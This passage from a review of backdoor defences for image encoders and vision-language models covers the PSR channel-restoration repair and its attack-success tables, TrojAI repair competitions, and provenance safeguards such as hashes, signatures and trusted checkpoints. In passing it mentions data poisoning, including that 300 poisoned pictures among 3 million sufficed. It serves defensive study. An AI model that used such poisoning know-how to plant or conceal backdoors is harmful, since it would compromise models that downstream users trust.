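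Han and colleagues report that MIMIC does little harm to clean encoders, with accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% on three tasks after the procedure. They report the same three accuracies for the encoders repaired after a BadEncoder attack. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on all three tasks, so one set may have been copied from the other. The result on clean encoders should therefore be repeated.

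In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more limited repair for models that write about pictures, called Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR). It applies when someone has fine-tuned only the projector between the image encoder and the language model. They found that the same small weight changes harm performance on clean pictures more in a backdoored projector than in a clean one.

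PSR uses this fragility to choose what to repair. It multiplies each output channel of the projector (one of the numbers that a layer produces) by

θ(1 + δ)

where θ is a score between 0 and 1, and δ is a disturbance of at most 1.6%. The procedure alternates between finding the disturbances that do the most damage on 256 clean examples and adjusting the scores to limit that damage. Fragile channels tend to end up with low scores. PSR then returns the lowest-scoring channels in each layer, typically 30% of them, to their values before fine-tuning.

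The test covered six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs), including those from a comparison in which the experimenters restored the same number of randomly chosen channels.

| Model and task | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Random channels restored | PSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 92.4–99.4% | 0–99.4% | 0.7–34.1% | 0–1.6% |
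| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 94.2–99.9% | 0.8–100% | 0.2–53.0% | 0.1–1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 91.3–99.3% | 0–99.3% | 16.4–67.8% | 0–1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 90.6–96.3% | 0–96.2% | 4.0–13.1% | 0–0.6% |

Restoring randomly chosen channels removed much of the backdoor, so much of PSR's success comes from having the old weights. Choosing the channels well made the result reliable. Performance on clean images usually changed little, though for one attack LLaVA-1.5's question-answering accuracy fell from 41.6% to 26.6%. Liu and colleagues also trained backdoors specifically to survive PSR, and none kept an ASR above 3%.

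PSR makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance, and it worked on patches, overlays and warping. But it assumes that the backdoor is in the projector and that the defender has a clean earlier copy. It probably wouldn't remove a backdoor like BadVision, which is in the image encoder. A defender with that copy could instead restore the whole projector. In tests with four of the attacks on Qwen3-VL, this reduced the ASR to zero, but it discarded the fine-tuning, and a standard measure of caption quality fell from about 125 to 69.

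TrojAI ran its own competitions for repairing models. It scored each entry by its "fidelity":

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair that cuts the ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 80% to 76% scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. On image classifiers, one team scored 0.94 with a network that was trained on models known to be backdoored and corrects the classifier's internal activity for each image. The task was harder for large language models. The best of the seven listed entries scored 0.52, and the third, which appears to be the organisers' own example, scored 0.45.

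Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a Trojan without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that they removed the Trojan completely, especially since measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

### Where the model came from

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine safeguards such as careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance (its documented origin and history), input filtering and continuous monitoring. Provenance checks can be used whatever the trigger looks like, but they rely on honest and careful record-keeping.

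A data record can list every file used in training, together with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. A developer who downloads the dataset later can then detect pictures that have been replaced, for example by someone who bought the expired domain that hosted them. The hashes can't reveal pictures that were already poisoned when the record was made, and Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned pictures among 3 million to plant a backdoor. The list also doesn't prove that the supplier trained on those files and nothing else.

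A digital signature on the weights shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly that file. It would expose an attacker who alters a reputable company's encoder and passes it off as the original. It can't show that the encoder was clean when the company signed it, so it offers no protection against a provider that is dishonest or that unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model needs a new signature from whoever fine-tuned it, and a reason to trust that person.

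A defender with a trusted checkpoint, an earlier copy that she believes is clean, can see which weights have changed. If the image encoder and the language model match their official releases exactly, any tampering with the weights since then must be in the projector, which is the situation PSR was designed for. AMDET and EntropyScan need a similar copy for comparison. But if the official release already had a backdoor, the comparison would show no difference, and restoring the old weights would leave the backdoor in place.
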